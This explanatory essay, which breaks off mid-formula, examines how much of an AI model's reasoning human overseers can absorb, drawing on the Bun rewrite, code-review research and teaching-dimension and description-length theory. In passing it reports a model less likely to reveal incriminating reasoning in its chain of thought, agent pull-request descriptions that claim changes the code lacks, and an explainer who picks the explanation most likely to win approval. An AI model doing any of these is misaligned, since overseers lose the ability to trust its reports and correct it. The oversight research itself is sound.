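# How much of an AI model's reasoning people can be taught, and what that means for oversight

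## What an overseer has to learn from an AI model

Human oversight of AI means that a person can approve, reject or correct what an AI model does. The overseer seldom watches the work itself and relies mostly on explanations, such as a summary of what the model did, the reasons it gives and perhaps a log of its steps. Models now produce work much faster than people can study it, so how much the overseer can learn from an explanation in the time available limits some kinds of oversight, but not all.

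Software already has the problem on a large scale. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun (a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser), accepted a change to it of just over a million lines. Anthropic's AI model Claude had written them in 11 days, translating Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He is not a neutral witness, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, but he describes in unusual detail what he did before accepting the change.

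He did not read all of it, which would have meant reading three lines a second, eight hours a day, for all 11 days. He read a lot of the new code side by side with the old. For the rest, he relied on Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks, and on other copies of Claude that saw only the changed lines and were told to assume the code was wrong. He also looked at whether these reviewers were catching real discrepancies. The change still introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and stopped working), which the team has since fixed.

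Most changes to shared software are smaller and arrive as a pull request, a proposal that shows the changed lines and the author's description of them. In *Information Needs in Code Review*, Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) start from seven things reviewers need to know, which earlier researchers had identified from 900 review discussions. Reviewers need to know whether they have understood the change correctly, why the author made it, how it fits the surrounding code, whether the project needs it, whether a better solution exists, whether the author should split it up, and who has the expertise to judge it. For changes by AI agents, Estes and colleagues add four more needs: what testing shows, what else the change affects, whether the description matches the code, and which model wrote it from what prompt.

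A translation like Bun's is an easy case by this list, because the old program defines what the new one should do and a test suite already existed to compare them. When an agent proposes a new feature, the overseer has no earlier version to compare it with and no existing tests for it.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise models on tasks that those people could not do or judge unaided. Sumner's AI reviewers are an everyday example. Other methods split a large task into pieces that a person can judge one at a time, have one model monitor another, or have two models argue opposite sides before a human judge (debate). All of them leave the person something to read and decide, though the amount varies widely.

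### Four things that people call a model's reasoning

If the reviewer asks for the agent's reasoning, "reasoning" can mean any of four things, and an overseer has much better access to some of them than to others.

The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. They determine what the model would do on any input. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private. Even someone who has the weights can't understand the model just by reading the numbers.

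A model's internal computation is the arithmetic it does with its weights on a particular input. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record every intermediate number. Interpretability researchers try to turn these recordings into explanations people can understand.

The chain of thought is the text that a model writes, in more or less ordinary language, while working towards an answer. An overseer may not get to see it. OpenAI shows users of its hosted models only a summary, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of AI governance measures. OpenAI's developer guide *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason. The company's open-weight gpt-oss models do return the raw text, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains. Anthropic's interface can be set to return the full text, a summary or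 nothing, and *Beyond Training* lists "nothing" as the default for the Fable and Mythos models.

Even the full text of a model's chain of thought may not reflect what the model computed. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, treat this as one of five conditions for monitoring: the model has to need the text for complex reasoning, the text has to be readable, it has to reflect the model's computation, a monitor has to be able to catch harmful behaviour in it, and it has to give the monitor something that the model's actions alone don't. Some of these conditions are getting harder to meet. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

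The last item is the argument that the model writes for a reader, such as the description on a pull request. Every overseer can see it, but it is the least closely tied to what happened inside the model. It can even be wrong about the code it accompanies. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), a study of 23,247 pull requests by agents that Estes and colleagues cite, found serious mismatches in only 1.7% of them. The most common mismatch was the "phantom change", where the description mentions work that the code does not contain. The 1.7% figure covers only errors that can be found by comparing the description with the code, so it would not include a false account of *why* the agent made a change.

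Agents also leave a log, which mixes chain of thought with a record of the files they opened, the commands they ran and the results. Estes and colleagues propose extracting a short summary of this log for reviewers. The summary would cite the log for every item and label the agent's stated reasons so that nobody mistakes them for observed facts. By their mapping, the log fully meets only one of the eleven needs, knowing which model made the change and from what prompt, and partly meets most of the others.

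### Absorbing, checking and trusting

A bug in the Bun rewrite shows what it would mean to learn a model's reasoning. Claude had written code that passed a piece of memory to a library and then freed it immediately, while the library was still using it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but an AI reviewer caught the mistake. Here, absorbing an explanation means understanding it well enough to predict or judge new cases with it. Someone who has absorbed the explanation of this bug can find the same mistake in a file that nobody has pointed out.

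Checking a claim requires less than absorbing the reasoning behind it, because the overseer only has to reach a correct verdict. An overseer can also accept the claim without checking it because its source has a good record. The philosopher Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses a standard example of this, in which a child knows from someone else's word that faulty wiring caused a fire but cannot explain how wiring would start one. Wei also stresses that understanding comes in degrees. A schoolchild and an astrophysicist may both understand why the Earth orbits the Sun, by different standards. Absorbing an explanation also comes in degrees, so anyone who says that a person has absorbed one should also say what range of new cases that person can handle.

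Code reviewers normally rely a good deal on trust, because they know the author's past work. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human and AI authors. For AI-written changes, respondents put less weight on the author's record, and 55.2% counted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence for approval, against 28.5% for human-written changes. If doubts remained at the end, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% a human-written one. So when the record is missing, people say they think the change through themselves, which takes the most effort.

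What developers say may differ from what they do. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label made no statistically supported difference, but complexity did, with developers accepting more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

Oversight can work even when people can't absorb a model's reasoning. Suppose a machine reports that 8,633 is 89 times 97. Finding those factors takes a search, and for much larger numbers the machine might use a method that no person could follow, but one multiplication is enough to confirm the answer in either case. Bun's test suite works in the same way, since a test compares what the program does with what it should do, regardless of how the code was written. In its guide to such projects, Anthropic tells developers to review the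 results of the process instead of the code, and to test the tests by running them on deliberately broken code to confirm that they fail.

Still, a check settles only the claim it tests. One of Bun's regressions came from a line that looks nearly the same in Zig and Rust. The line ran in every version of the Zig program, but the Rust compiler deletes it, along with the useful work inside it, from the version that users get. The version that developers use for debugging worked, and all the tests passed even though the users' version was broken.

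Someone also has to pick the claims worth checking, which takes some understanding of the purpose of the work. Lamb (2026), a maintainer of the database project Apache DataFusion, writes in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that he still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or a problem nobody has. Testing the code against its own description would not catch that. Some claims also have no known short check. For example, "This program never leaks a password" is a claim about every possible input, so passing a finite list of tests doesn't prove it.

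### Explanation as a message to a learner

A small example introduces terms for describing how much an explanation has to convey. Suppose an AI monitor screens proposed changes and decides which ones to send to a person based only on how many files a change touches, from one to eight. The monitor's rule is a *concept*, which means it gives a yes or no for every possible input. Suppose the overseer is sure that the rule has the form "send anything that touches at least *k* files". The eight such rules, one for each *k*, make up the overseer's *concept class*, the set of rules that a learner is prepared to consider.

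A *bit* is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely rules takes three bits, because each well-chosen question halves the list. An overseer who ruled nothing out would face 2⁸ = 256 rules, since each of the eight inputs could get either answer, and would need eight bits. The monitor is the same in both cases, and the number of bits differs only because the overseer starts with different beliefs about it.

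Yang, Folke and Shafto, in *Abstraction, validation, and generalization for explainable artificial intelligence*, build a general account of explanation on this dependence. They call it Bayesian teaching. A teacher wants a learner to reach a target Θ, which can be as large as all of a model's parameters or as small as one prediction, and picks an explanation *x* to get the learner there. The teacher works with a model of the learner, P_L(Θ | x), which is the probability that the learner gives to the target after seeing *x*. The probability that the teacher picks *x* is then

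$$P_T(x \mid \Theta) = \frac{P_L(\Theta \mid x)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x' \in \Omega} P_L(\Theta \mid x')\,P(x')}$$

where Ω is the pool of available explanations and P(x) is the weight that each one has beforehand. A designer can use P(x) to favour short or simple explanations.

Put the monitor into the formula. The true cut-off is 5, the overseer starts with all eight cut-offs equally likely, and the monitor may show one labelled case. "A change to eight files gets sent" fits every cut-off, so the overseer's probability for 5 stays at 1/8. "A change to four files does not get sent" leaves only 5, 6, 7 and 8 and raises the probability to 1/4, the best that a single case can do. If all cases have equal weight beforehand, the teacher picks the four-file case about 18% of the time and the eight-file case about 9%. A teacher who wants only the best explanation takes the one with the highest probability.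 Show the overseer one more case, that a change to five files does get sent, and only the true rule is left. (The theory of teaching sets asks how few such cases are enough for a given concept class.)

This teaching works because the teacher's model of the learner is right and the true rule is in the learner's concept class. Yang and colleagues warn that a wrong learner model leads to unreliable and confusing explanations. A wrong concept class can have a worse effect, making the learner confident in a false rule. Suppose the monitor really sends every change that touches an *odd* number of files. It still doesn't send the four-file change and still sends the five-file one, so the overseer still concludes with complete confidence that the cut-off is 5. She is wrong about four of the eight inputs, and nothing she has seen would make her suspect it.

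The formula also doesn't require the target to be true. Yang and colleagues want the learner's picture to match the AI system, but a teacher could replace Θ with "this change is safe" and choose the explanation most likely to win approval.

### Time to learn against time to decide

Suppose an explanation has to convey *I* bits to a particular overseer, who learns at *r* bits per second and must decide within *D* seconds. The overseer can absorb the explanation in time only if *I*/*r* is no larger than *D*. Nobody can measure *I* exactly for a real explanation, and *r* varies with the material and the person, so this comparison is more useful for organising the evidence than for calculating.

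Claude's translation of Bun is a million lines long, but it follows the old program almost line for line, and Sumner points out that anyone who understands the old code understands the new. So *I* was far smaller than the text for him, though it would have been enormous for someone who didn't know the old code.

The time available for review also varies. Sumner could have waited another month, though with some drawbacks. An overseer who has to approve each of an agent's commands as it works may have only seconds. Lamb's case lies in between. One account sent his project 12 pull requests in under three hours, so keeping up with that account alone would have left a reviewer less than 15 minutes for each. Open pull requests at DataFusion rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October. By contrast, a programmer who used Claude Code to write almost 19,000 lines for the Node.js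 project reports on the blog Adventures in Nodeland that he checked every line. His change was less than a fiftieth the size of the Bun change, and he had designed its architecture himself.

Theorems can give a lower bound on *I*, because they establish the minimum number of examples that any teacher needs for a given concept class. The bound holds only for the class and the learner that the theorem assumes, and a person with better prior knowledge can learn from fewer examples. Measurements of reading and memory give a range for *r*, mostly from material much easier than a model's reasoning.

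Experiments can test the outcome directly by giving people an explanation and then new cases to judge. Estes and colleagues plan one for code review, in which reviewers will see the changed lines alone, the raw log, or the extracted summary. Their main measure will be how often people approve incorrect changes, because overall accuracy could hide that failure. These experiments have to use tasks where the researchers already know the right answer, which tends to keep the tasks small.

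Field records cover real tasks and real deadlines, but usually offer nothing to compare them with. Bun's 19 regressions, for example, are only the ones found so far. No one knows how many a full human reading would have caught before the merge, or how many remain undiscovered.

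## The fewest examples that can teach a rule

In the example of the AI monitor, two cases were enough to teach the overseer the rule: the monitor doesn't send a change to four files, and it does send a change to five. Such a pair is a *teaching set*, a set of labelled examples that only one concept in the learner's concept class fits. (A labelled example is an input together with the correct yes or no for it.) Ayumi Shinohara and Satoru Miyano introduced teaching sets in 1991, and Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, arrived at the same idea independently. The *teaching dimension* of a class C is the number of examples needed to teach its hardest concept, when the teacher uses the smallest teaching set for each:

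$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C}\ \min\{|S| : S \text{ is a teaching set for } c \text{ in } C\}$$

The monitor's eight cut-offs have a teaching dimension of 2. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) points out that a million cut-offs would too, because the teacher only has to show the two inputs on either side of the boundary. Without a teacher, a learner who picks her own questions can halve the range each time, so she needs about log₂ *n* questions for *n* cut-offs, or 20 for a million. *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression* (Doliwa, Fan and colleagues, 2014) cites a lower bound of about this size even for a learner who may propose a whole rule and get back an input where it fails. A learner who sees random examples needs 1.5 million draws on average to pin down the exact cut-off among a million, because she has to see both inputs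 next to the boundary.

Two examples can carry as much information as 20 answers, because naming even one input out of a million takes about 20 bits. The teacher conveys the cut-off through the choice of input. The teaching dimension counts only the number of examples, not how long each one takes to state or read.

The usual measure for learning from random examples is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs that a concept class can label in every possible way. Cut-offs have VC dimension 1 because some send a change to three files and others hold it back, but none sends a change to three files and holds back a change to six. If a class has VC dimension *d*, a learner who can tolerate errors on a fraction ε of inputs needs roughly *d*/ε random examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. A class with a low VC dimension is not necessarily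 easy to teach, though it would be natural to expect so.

### A model with at most one fault

Suppose a model accepts *n* different inputs, and the overseer knows that it misbehaves on at most one of them. Her concept class has *n* + 1 rules, one for each input where the model might misbehave and one for no misbehavior. The class goes back to Goldman and Kearns. *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion* (Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) uses it to compare ways of teaching.

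If the model has a fault, one example showing it teaches the rule, because only one rule in the class has a fault at that input. If the model has no fault, the teacher has to show all *n* inputs, because the overseer can't exclude a fault at any input left out. The teaching dimension is therefore *n*, although the VC dimension is only 1, since no rule in the class has faults at two inputs.

Checking only some of the inputs doesn't help her much either. Suppose she starts with even odds that one input is faulty, and thinks each is equally likely to be the one. If she checks half the inputs and finds no fault, the probability that there is one drops only from 1/2 to 1/3. If she checks 90% and finds none, it is still 1/11.

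The VC dimension is low because it concerns a weaker goal, which is to be right about most inputs rather than all of them. If at most one of a million inputs triggers a fault, an overseer who always says "no fault" without looking is right about at least 999,999 of them. That accuracy would be excellent for a spam filter, but it is not good enough if the remaining input makes the model leak a password, particularly since an attacker who knows about that input won't choose inputs at random.

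The teaching dimension is also a worst-case measure. All but one of the rules in this class need a single example, and the average over the *n* + 1 rules is less than two. Unfortunately, the one rule that needs more than one example, "no fault", is the one an overseer most often wants to confirm.

Some classes have the opposite pattern, where the VC dimension is as high as you like but one example is enough to teach any rule. You can build such a class by giving each rule an input for which only that rule outputs yes. Similarly, a software version number identifies a program's entire behaviour to a reader who already knows what every version does.

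### Letting silence mean "no fault"

The overseer and the teacher could agree that the teacher will point out the fault if there is one and otherwise say nothing. The overseer then needs only one example if there is a fault and none if there isn't. For a million inputs, this agreement cuts the worst case from a million examples to one.

The saving depends on the teacher. An overseer who sees all *n* inputs and can judge each one doesn't have to trust whoever chose them. But if the teacher reports nothing, the overseer can't tell whether the teacher hid a fault, missed it, or had none to report, so she is relying on the teacher's competence as well as honesty. One remedy is to test the teacher's competence, as Sumner did with his AI reviewers. Another is to bring in an opponent who has a reason to point out the fault (see "How little a debate judge has to read").

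Learning theorists have a general version of such agreements, *recursive teaching*, which Sandra Zilles and others proposed in 2011. The teacher and the learner both sort the concepts by how easy they are to teach:

1. Find the concepts with the smallest teaching sets in the class, and assign those sets to them.
2. Remove these concepts from the class.
3. Repeat with what is left. The later concepts have fewer rivals, so their teaching sets can be smaller than they would have been at the start.

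The *recursive teaching dimension* is the largest number of examples needed to teach any rule in the round that removes it. In the class with at most one fault, the first round removes the *n* rules that have a fault, each of which takes one example to teach. "No fault" is then the only rule left, so it needs no examples. The recursive teaching dimension is therefore 1, compared with a teaching dimension of *n*.

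A learner can also follow a fixed order of preference among rules and pick the most preferred one that fits the examples. For finite classes of rules, teaching with the best such order takes exactly as many examples as recursive teaching. Many people already apply an order like this to software, presuming that it works until someone shows them a bug.

### Telling a convention from a code

If the teacher and the learner can make agreements beforehand, it is hard to decide which agreements to rule out. They could number all the rules and inputs, then use input 17 to teach rule 17. Every rule would take one example, but only because the learner had already memorised the numbering. A theory that allowed this would give no useful lower bound on the number of examples needed to teach a rule.

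Most of the field excludes such codes by requiring that, once the learner has settled on a concept, further true examples of it don't change her mind. Sally Goldman and David Mathias proposed this condition in the 1990s. The silence convention meets it, because after silence the overseer believes that there is no fault, and she still believes this if she then sees that inputs 7 and 12 work properly. The numbering code fails, because a learner who sees inputs 17 and 40 together can't tell which of the two was the message.

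Fallat and colleagues use *non-clashing teaching* to find the fewest examples a teacher needs under this condition. Two concepts clash if each fits the examples the teacher uses for the other, and the teacher must choose examples so that no two concepts clash. The *non-clashing dimension* is the smallest number of examples per concept that makes this possible.

The two conditions are equivalent. To see that every teacher who satisfies the Goldman–Mathias condition is non-clashing, suppose such a teacher has two concepts *A* and *B* that clash. If the learner sees both sets of teaching examples at once, everything she sees is true of *A* and includes *A*'s teaching examples, so she must answer *A*. By the same argument she must answer *B*, which is impossible. Fallat and colleagues also prove the converse. So no method that satisfies the condition can need fewer examples than non-clashing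 teaching.

A tiny case shows how it works, and also why some researchers are uneasy about it. Say a monitor sees only two kinds of change, to code and to documentation, and the overseer rules nothing out. There are four possible rules, and the teacher may show one example. Ann and Ben are both valid non-clashing teachers:

| Rule to teach | Ann shows | Ben shows |
|---|---|---|
| Send neither | Code: not sent | Documentation: not sent |
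| Send code only | Documentation: not sent | Code: sent |
| Send documentation only | Documentation: sent | Code: not sent |
| Send both | Code: sent | Documentation: sent |

A learner who knows her teacher is Ann can learn each of the four rules from one example. But Ben uses the same four messages with different meanings, and a learner who mistakes him for Ann gets every rule wrong. Fallat and colleagues suggest that knowing which teacher you have is a kind of collusion too. They define a stricter condition, under which no other teacher may use the same set of messages differently. For finite classes, recursive teaching is the most efficient method that meets this condition.

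Others think the Goldman–Mathias condition is already too strict. Simon and Telle (2026), in *Matching based Parameters*, note that recent papers have questioned whether it is natural in every application. In *On Batch Teaching with Sample Complexity Bounded by VCD*, Mansouri, Simon and colleagues describe a teacher who asks a student to prove a theorem from premises A, B and C. The student finds a proof that uses only A and B, but starts to doubt it because the teacher presumably mentioned C for a reason. Premise C was true and consistent with the proof, yet it changed the student's mind. This reaction seems normal to me, and an overseer who finds an irrelevant detail in an explanation may well take it as a hint.

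If an overseer rules nothing out, these conventions reduce the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor. With *n* inputs, the teaching dimension and the recursive teaching dimension are both *n*, and the non-clashing dimension is *n*/2, rounded up. It can't be lower, because every rule has *n* neighbours that differ from it at a single input, and for each pair of neighbours the teacher has to show that input for at least one of the two. Mansouri and colleagues consider a weaker condition that only forbids one rule's examples from being a subset of another's. Even then, the teacher needs between 0.22*n* and 0.23*n* examples when *n* is large. Prior knowledge reduces the number much more. An overseer who knows that the rule is a cut-off needs two examples.

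### How the counts compare with the VC dimension

Since the plain teaching dimension can be *n* when the VC dimension is 1, neither limits the other. Recursive teaching behaves better. Doliwa and colleagues show that every class of VC dimension 1 has recursive teaching dimension 1, and that in many other natural classes the recursive teaching dimension is no higher than the VC dimension. For finite classes in general, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*, proved that

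$$\mathrm{RTD}(C) \le 39.3752\,d^2 - 3.6330\,d$$

where *d* is the VC dimension. Neither the number of inputs nor the number of rules appears in the bound, so an honest teacher and a learner who share an order can cope with an enormous input space if the class is simple enough. The numbers themselves are loose. For *d* = 2 the formula gives about 150, while earlier work had already shown that six examples are enough, and the hardest class known needs three.

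Hu and colleagues prove the bound by finding one concept in the class that is easy to teach. They take a small batch of inputs and label them in whichever way leaves the fewest concepts, but at least one. The remaining concepts must form a simpler class, because otherwise some other labelling would have left even fewer. They then repeat the step on those concepts. The number of rounds and the size of the largest batch are both proportional to *d*, which gives the *d*² bound. A bound proportional to *d* would follow if the batches could have a fixed size, but Hu and colleagues could not show that, and they left open whether such a bound holds.

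The recursive teaching dimension can certainly exceed the VC dimension. The smallest example is a class that Manfred Warmuth found, with five inputs and ten rules. Arrange the inputs in a circle. For each pair of neighbours, one rule says yes to just that pair, and another says yes to the pair and to the input opposite it. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rules are:

| Pair of neighbours | Yes to the pair only | Yes to the pair and the opposite input |
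|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 11000 | 11010 |
| 2 and 3 | 01100 | 01101 |
| 3 and 4 | 00110 | 10110 |
| 4 and 5 | 00011 | 01011 |
| 5 and 1 | 10001 | 10101 |

All four combinations of labels occur on any two inputs, but no three inputs have all eight, so the VC dimension is exactly 2. Each combination on two inputs occurs in at least two rules. For example, inputs 1 and 2 are both yes in 11000 and in 11010. Two examples therefore never single out a rule, so every rule in the class needs at least three. Doliwa and colleagues confirmed this by computer and proved that no smaller class has a recursive teaching dimension above its VC dimension.

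Combining *m* independent copies of the class gives a VC dimension of 2*m* and a recursive teaching dimension of 3*m*, so the gap can grow without limit while the ratio stays at 3/2. The highest ratio that Hu and colleagues report is 5/3, from a class that other researchers found with the help of a computer search. Classes whose recursive teaching dimension exceeds their VC dimension seem to be rare, since in a large class of randomly chosen concepts it is almost always lower.

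Nobody has found a class whose non-clashing dimension exceeds its VC dimension. In Warmuth's class, both are 2. Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, still called the general question open, but they settled it for one family of classes built from networks that can be drawn on paper without crossing links. Each concept in these classes consists of one node and its direct neighbours. Two examples per concept are always enough, whereas the best earlier bound was five. Khazaliya and Kuske also proved that deciding whether one example per concept is enough is NP-complete, so even a teacher who knows the whole class may have no fast way to find the best examples.

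*The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu and Li, 2026) claims a proof for all finite classes, but the proof has an error. It assumes that every class of VC dimension *d* has a set of *d* labelled examples that fits exactly one rule. Warmuth's class has VC dimension 2, and every pair of labelled examples that fits one rule in it also fits another, so the proof's procedure can't start. The theorem might still be true, but it needs a different proof.

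### When the teacher doesn't know what the learner believes

Everything so far assumes that the teacher knows the learner's concept class, but an AI model explaining itself to a person usually doesn't know which rules that person would consider. Dasgupta and colleagues studied how many more examples a teacher needs without this knowledge, starting with a teacher who has to choose all the examples in advance.

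One of their constructions uses the class with at most one fault. It divides the *n* inputs into *k* equal groups, and the learner believes that a fault could only be in one particular group. If the teacher knew which group, *n*/*k* examples would be enough to show there is no fault. A teacher who doesn't know has to show all *n*, because the learner may suspect any input the teacher leaves out.

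In another construction, the learner judges by a single feature, and the teacher doesn't know which. For example, reviewers might each have their own measure of a risky change, such as the number of files or lines. Each reviewer would need only two borderline cases, but a case that is borderline by one measure can be clear-cut by all the others. Dasgupta and colleagues arrange 2*k* inputs so that each is borderline for exactly one of *k* features, so the only set that works for every learner is all 2*k* inputs. They conclude that, in general, a teacher who doesn't know the class and can't interact with the learner does no better than by giving random examples.

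Quizzes improve matters a great deal. In their procedure, the teacher asks what the learner currently thinks about every input and notes the mistakes. Each input has a weight, which starts at 1/*n*, and the teacher keeps doubling the weights of the misjudged inputs until they add up to at least 1. When an input's weight passes a threshold that the teacher drew at random beforehand, the teacher shows the learner the right answer for it. The learner then updates her rule and the next quiz begins. Inputs that she keeps getting wrong are the most likely to become examples. If the best possible teaching set has *t* examples and the learner's class has *N* concepts, the expected number of examples is at most

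$$\bigl(1 + t\log_2(2n)\bigr)\left(\ln N + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where δ is the accepted chance that the procedure takes longer than it should. For a cut-off among a million inputs, with *t* = 2 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 790. That is a lot more than the two examples that would do if the teacher knew the class, and a lot less than a million.

The drawback is the quizzing, since each round may cover all million inputs and there can be about 40 rounds. Dasgupta and colleagues say that the procedure suits machines better than people. The teacher also can't skip most of the questions. Suppose the learner's class contains only "no fault" and "a fault at input *x*", and the teacher doesn't know *x*. The example at *x* would be enough to teach her that there is no fault, but to be sure of covering *x*, the teacher has to either quiz her on every input or show it to her.

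Teaching is easier if the learner can say "I'm not sure." The teacher asks her about each input once, in random order, and gives the answer only when the rules she still considers possible disagree. To learn a cut-off in the middle of a million inputs, she would need about 27 examples on average, but would still have to answer a million questions. This assumes she knows exactly when her remaining rules disagree, which Dasgupta and colleagues consider less reasonable for people.

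The quiz procedure was also tested on machine learners, stopping when accuracy came within 0.01 of what the learner achieved with all the data. On an artificial set of 4,000 points in two crescent shapes, 19 examples in five batches were enough, and the first two points alone raised accuracy above 75%. A set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits took 4,445 examples. So even a large reduction on realistic data can leave thousands of examples.

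### Human learners

The learner in these theorems remembers every example, never misreads one, and immediately works out which concepts still fit. People do none of this reliably, so the counts are best read as what an ideal student would need with the same concept class. (How people do in practice is the subject of "Experiments that taught people what a machine had learned".)

Forgetting is a bigger problem when an overseer is learning a rule than when she is checking one. She has to remember many examples and compare them to learn a complicated rule. When she is confirming that a model has no fault, she can forget each input once she has judged it, as long as she remembers whether any has failed.

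Errors do more damage to checking. Suppose she checks 1,000 inputs and misjudges 1% of them at random. If the model has no faults, she will still report about ten faults on average. If it has one, she has a 1% chance of missing it, and otherwise has to pick it out from the false alarms. Rechecking everything she flagged would remove most of the false alarms, but it wouldn't recover a fault she had missed.

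The theory also counts every example equally, no matter how long it takes to understand. At a second per image, a person could look at the 4,445 digits in about 75 minutes. If each example were a pull request that took 15 minutes to understand, the same number would take more than 1,100 hours, and even 19 would take nearly five hours.

Finally, the teacher in these models can't use words, which can reduce the number of examples needed. An overseer who rules nothing out about the eight-input monitor has to see all eight labels. If she is told that the monitor uses a cut-off, she needs at most two. But she then has to trust that claim or check it separately, because two examples may not reveal that it is false. A full statement of the rule, such as "send anything that touches at least five files", needs no examples, and the effort of teaching depends on the statement's length instead. The length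 of the shortest complete statement is called the description length, which is covered in "How short a complete explanation of a model can be".

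## How short a complete explanation of a model can be

The *description length* of an object, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. For example, the characters 01 repeated a million times make a string two million characters long, but a one-line program can print it. The results of two million coin tosses almost certainly have no such short program, so a program that prints them has to more or less list them.

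Most strings can't be shortened much, because there are too few short programs to describe them. There are 2^*m* strings of *m* bits, but fewer than 2^(*m*−10) programs shorter than *m* − 10 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program that saves more than 10 bits. The choice of programming language makes little difference to the description length of a long object, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another. No method can compute the description length of every object, so this measure is more useful for proving theorems than for measuring real models.

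A program that fully describes a model's behaviour has to give the same output as the model on every input. The weights, plus the code that runs them, are one such program. The shortest one may be much shorter, but nobody knows by how much.

### A much simpler explanation is wrong somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function *f* and an explanation as another function *g* that a person could use in its place. Writing K for description length, Rao's complexity gap theorem is

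$$K(g) < K(f) - c \ \Longrightarrow\ f(x) \neq g(x) \text{ for at least one input } x$$

where *c* is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The proof takes two lines. If *g* agreed with *f* on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*. Then K(*f*) could not be larger than K(*g*), which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem guarantees only that an explanation that is too short will be wrong about at least one input. In the earlier example, the model misbehaves on at most one of a million inputs. Saying "it misbehaves only on input 613,482" takes about 20 bits more than saying "it never misbehaves", and leaving out those bits makes the explanation wrong about a single input.

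Rao also gives a lower bound on the size of the error. In the worst case, the error is at least the smallest distance between a correct output and any other possible output. If the outputs are yes or no, this only restates that the explanation is wrong somewhere. If they lie on a continuous scale, the smallest distance is zero, so the bound only means that the error is at least zero. Rao concludes that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error all at once. This conclusion is weakened because its proof needs the unavoidable error to grow as models become more complex, and the bound does not grow with complexity. A model could be extremely complicated on inputs that almost never occur and simple on all the others.

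For some functions the error is large. Suppose a model's answers to 2^*n* yes-or-no questions are coin tosses. The chance that any one explanation gets at least three quarters of them right is at most e^(−2^*n*/8). There are fewer than 2^(*k*+1) explanations of up to *k* bits, so if *k* is small enough, probably none of them does that well. Rao claims this for explanations of up to nearly 2^*n* bits, which can't be right, because an explanation could list three quarters of the answers and give the more common answer for the rest, and it would get at most an eighth of all the answers wrong. But the proof works up to about 0.18 × 2^*n* bits. With about a million questions (*n* = 20), for nearly every such model, every explanation shorter than about 189,000 bits would be wrong at least a quarter of the time.

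Trained models are useful because their answers follow patterns that carry over to new questions, rather than being random. So this result doesn't tell us how long an approximate explanation of a language model has to be.

### Explaining one region of inputs

A *local* explanation covers only the inputs near one case, while a *global* explanation covers all inputs. With the same number of bits, the best local explanation is at least as accurate in its region as the best global one, and it can be far shorter for the same accuracy there.

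Suppose a model takes ten numbers between 0 and 1, its outputs for any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs, and the overseer can tolerate an error of 0.1. Rao's general method for a global explanation divides the input space into cells so small that one value per cell is accurate enough. Here it needs 16 divisions along each of the ten dimensions, or more than a trillion cells. A local explanation of all inputs within 0.1 of a given one needs only a single value, the model's output at that input.

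The trillion cells are an upper limit. A model that averages its ten inputs also meets these conditions, and one sentence explains it completely. Rao also shows that if real inputs lie on a surface with fewer dimensions, the explanation's length depends on the dimension of that surface. For example, a model might take 1,000 numbers but only ever receive inputs that vary in ten ways.

Rao also claims that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the region's radius. The proof holds only for regions so small that one value is enough. For a larger region, Rao describes a program that finds the right subregion and returns its value, but doesn't count the bits needed to store all those values. Doubling the radius in the example multiplies the volume by 2¹⁰, so the program might have to store around a thousand values.

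### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Rao compares an explanation with the model. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, also consider the task the model performs. They prove that four conditions can't all hold: the model's environment is complex, the model performs well, its explanation is short enough for people to understand, and the explanation is completely faithful. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpreter, can use it to compute the probability of every possible output to any precision.

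For one input *x*, one output *y* and a completely faithful explanation *e* of what the model does on *x*, their inequality is

$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + L|e| + 2\log_2\bigl(L|e|+1\bigr) \ \ge\ C(y \mid x) + c$$

- *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to *y*. If *y* is the right answer, a good model makes −log₂ *Q* small.
- |*e*| is the length of the explanation in characters, and *L* is the largest number of bits per character, which is 7 for plain ASCII text.
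- The term with the factor 2 is the cost of marking where the explanation ends.
- *C*(*y* | *x*) is the description length of *y* when the program can use *x* for free. In a complex environment, it is large for typical right answers.
- *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output.

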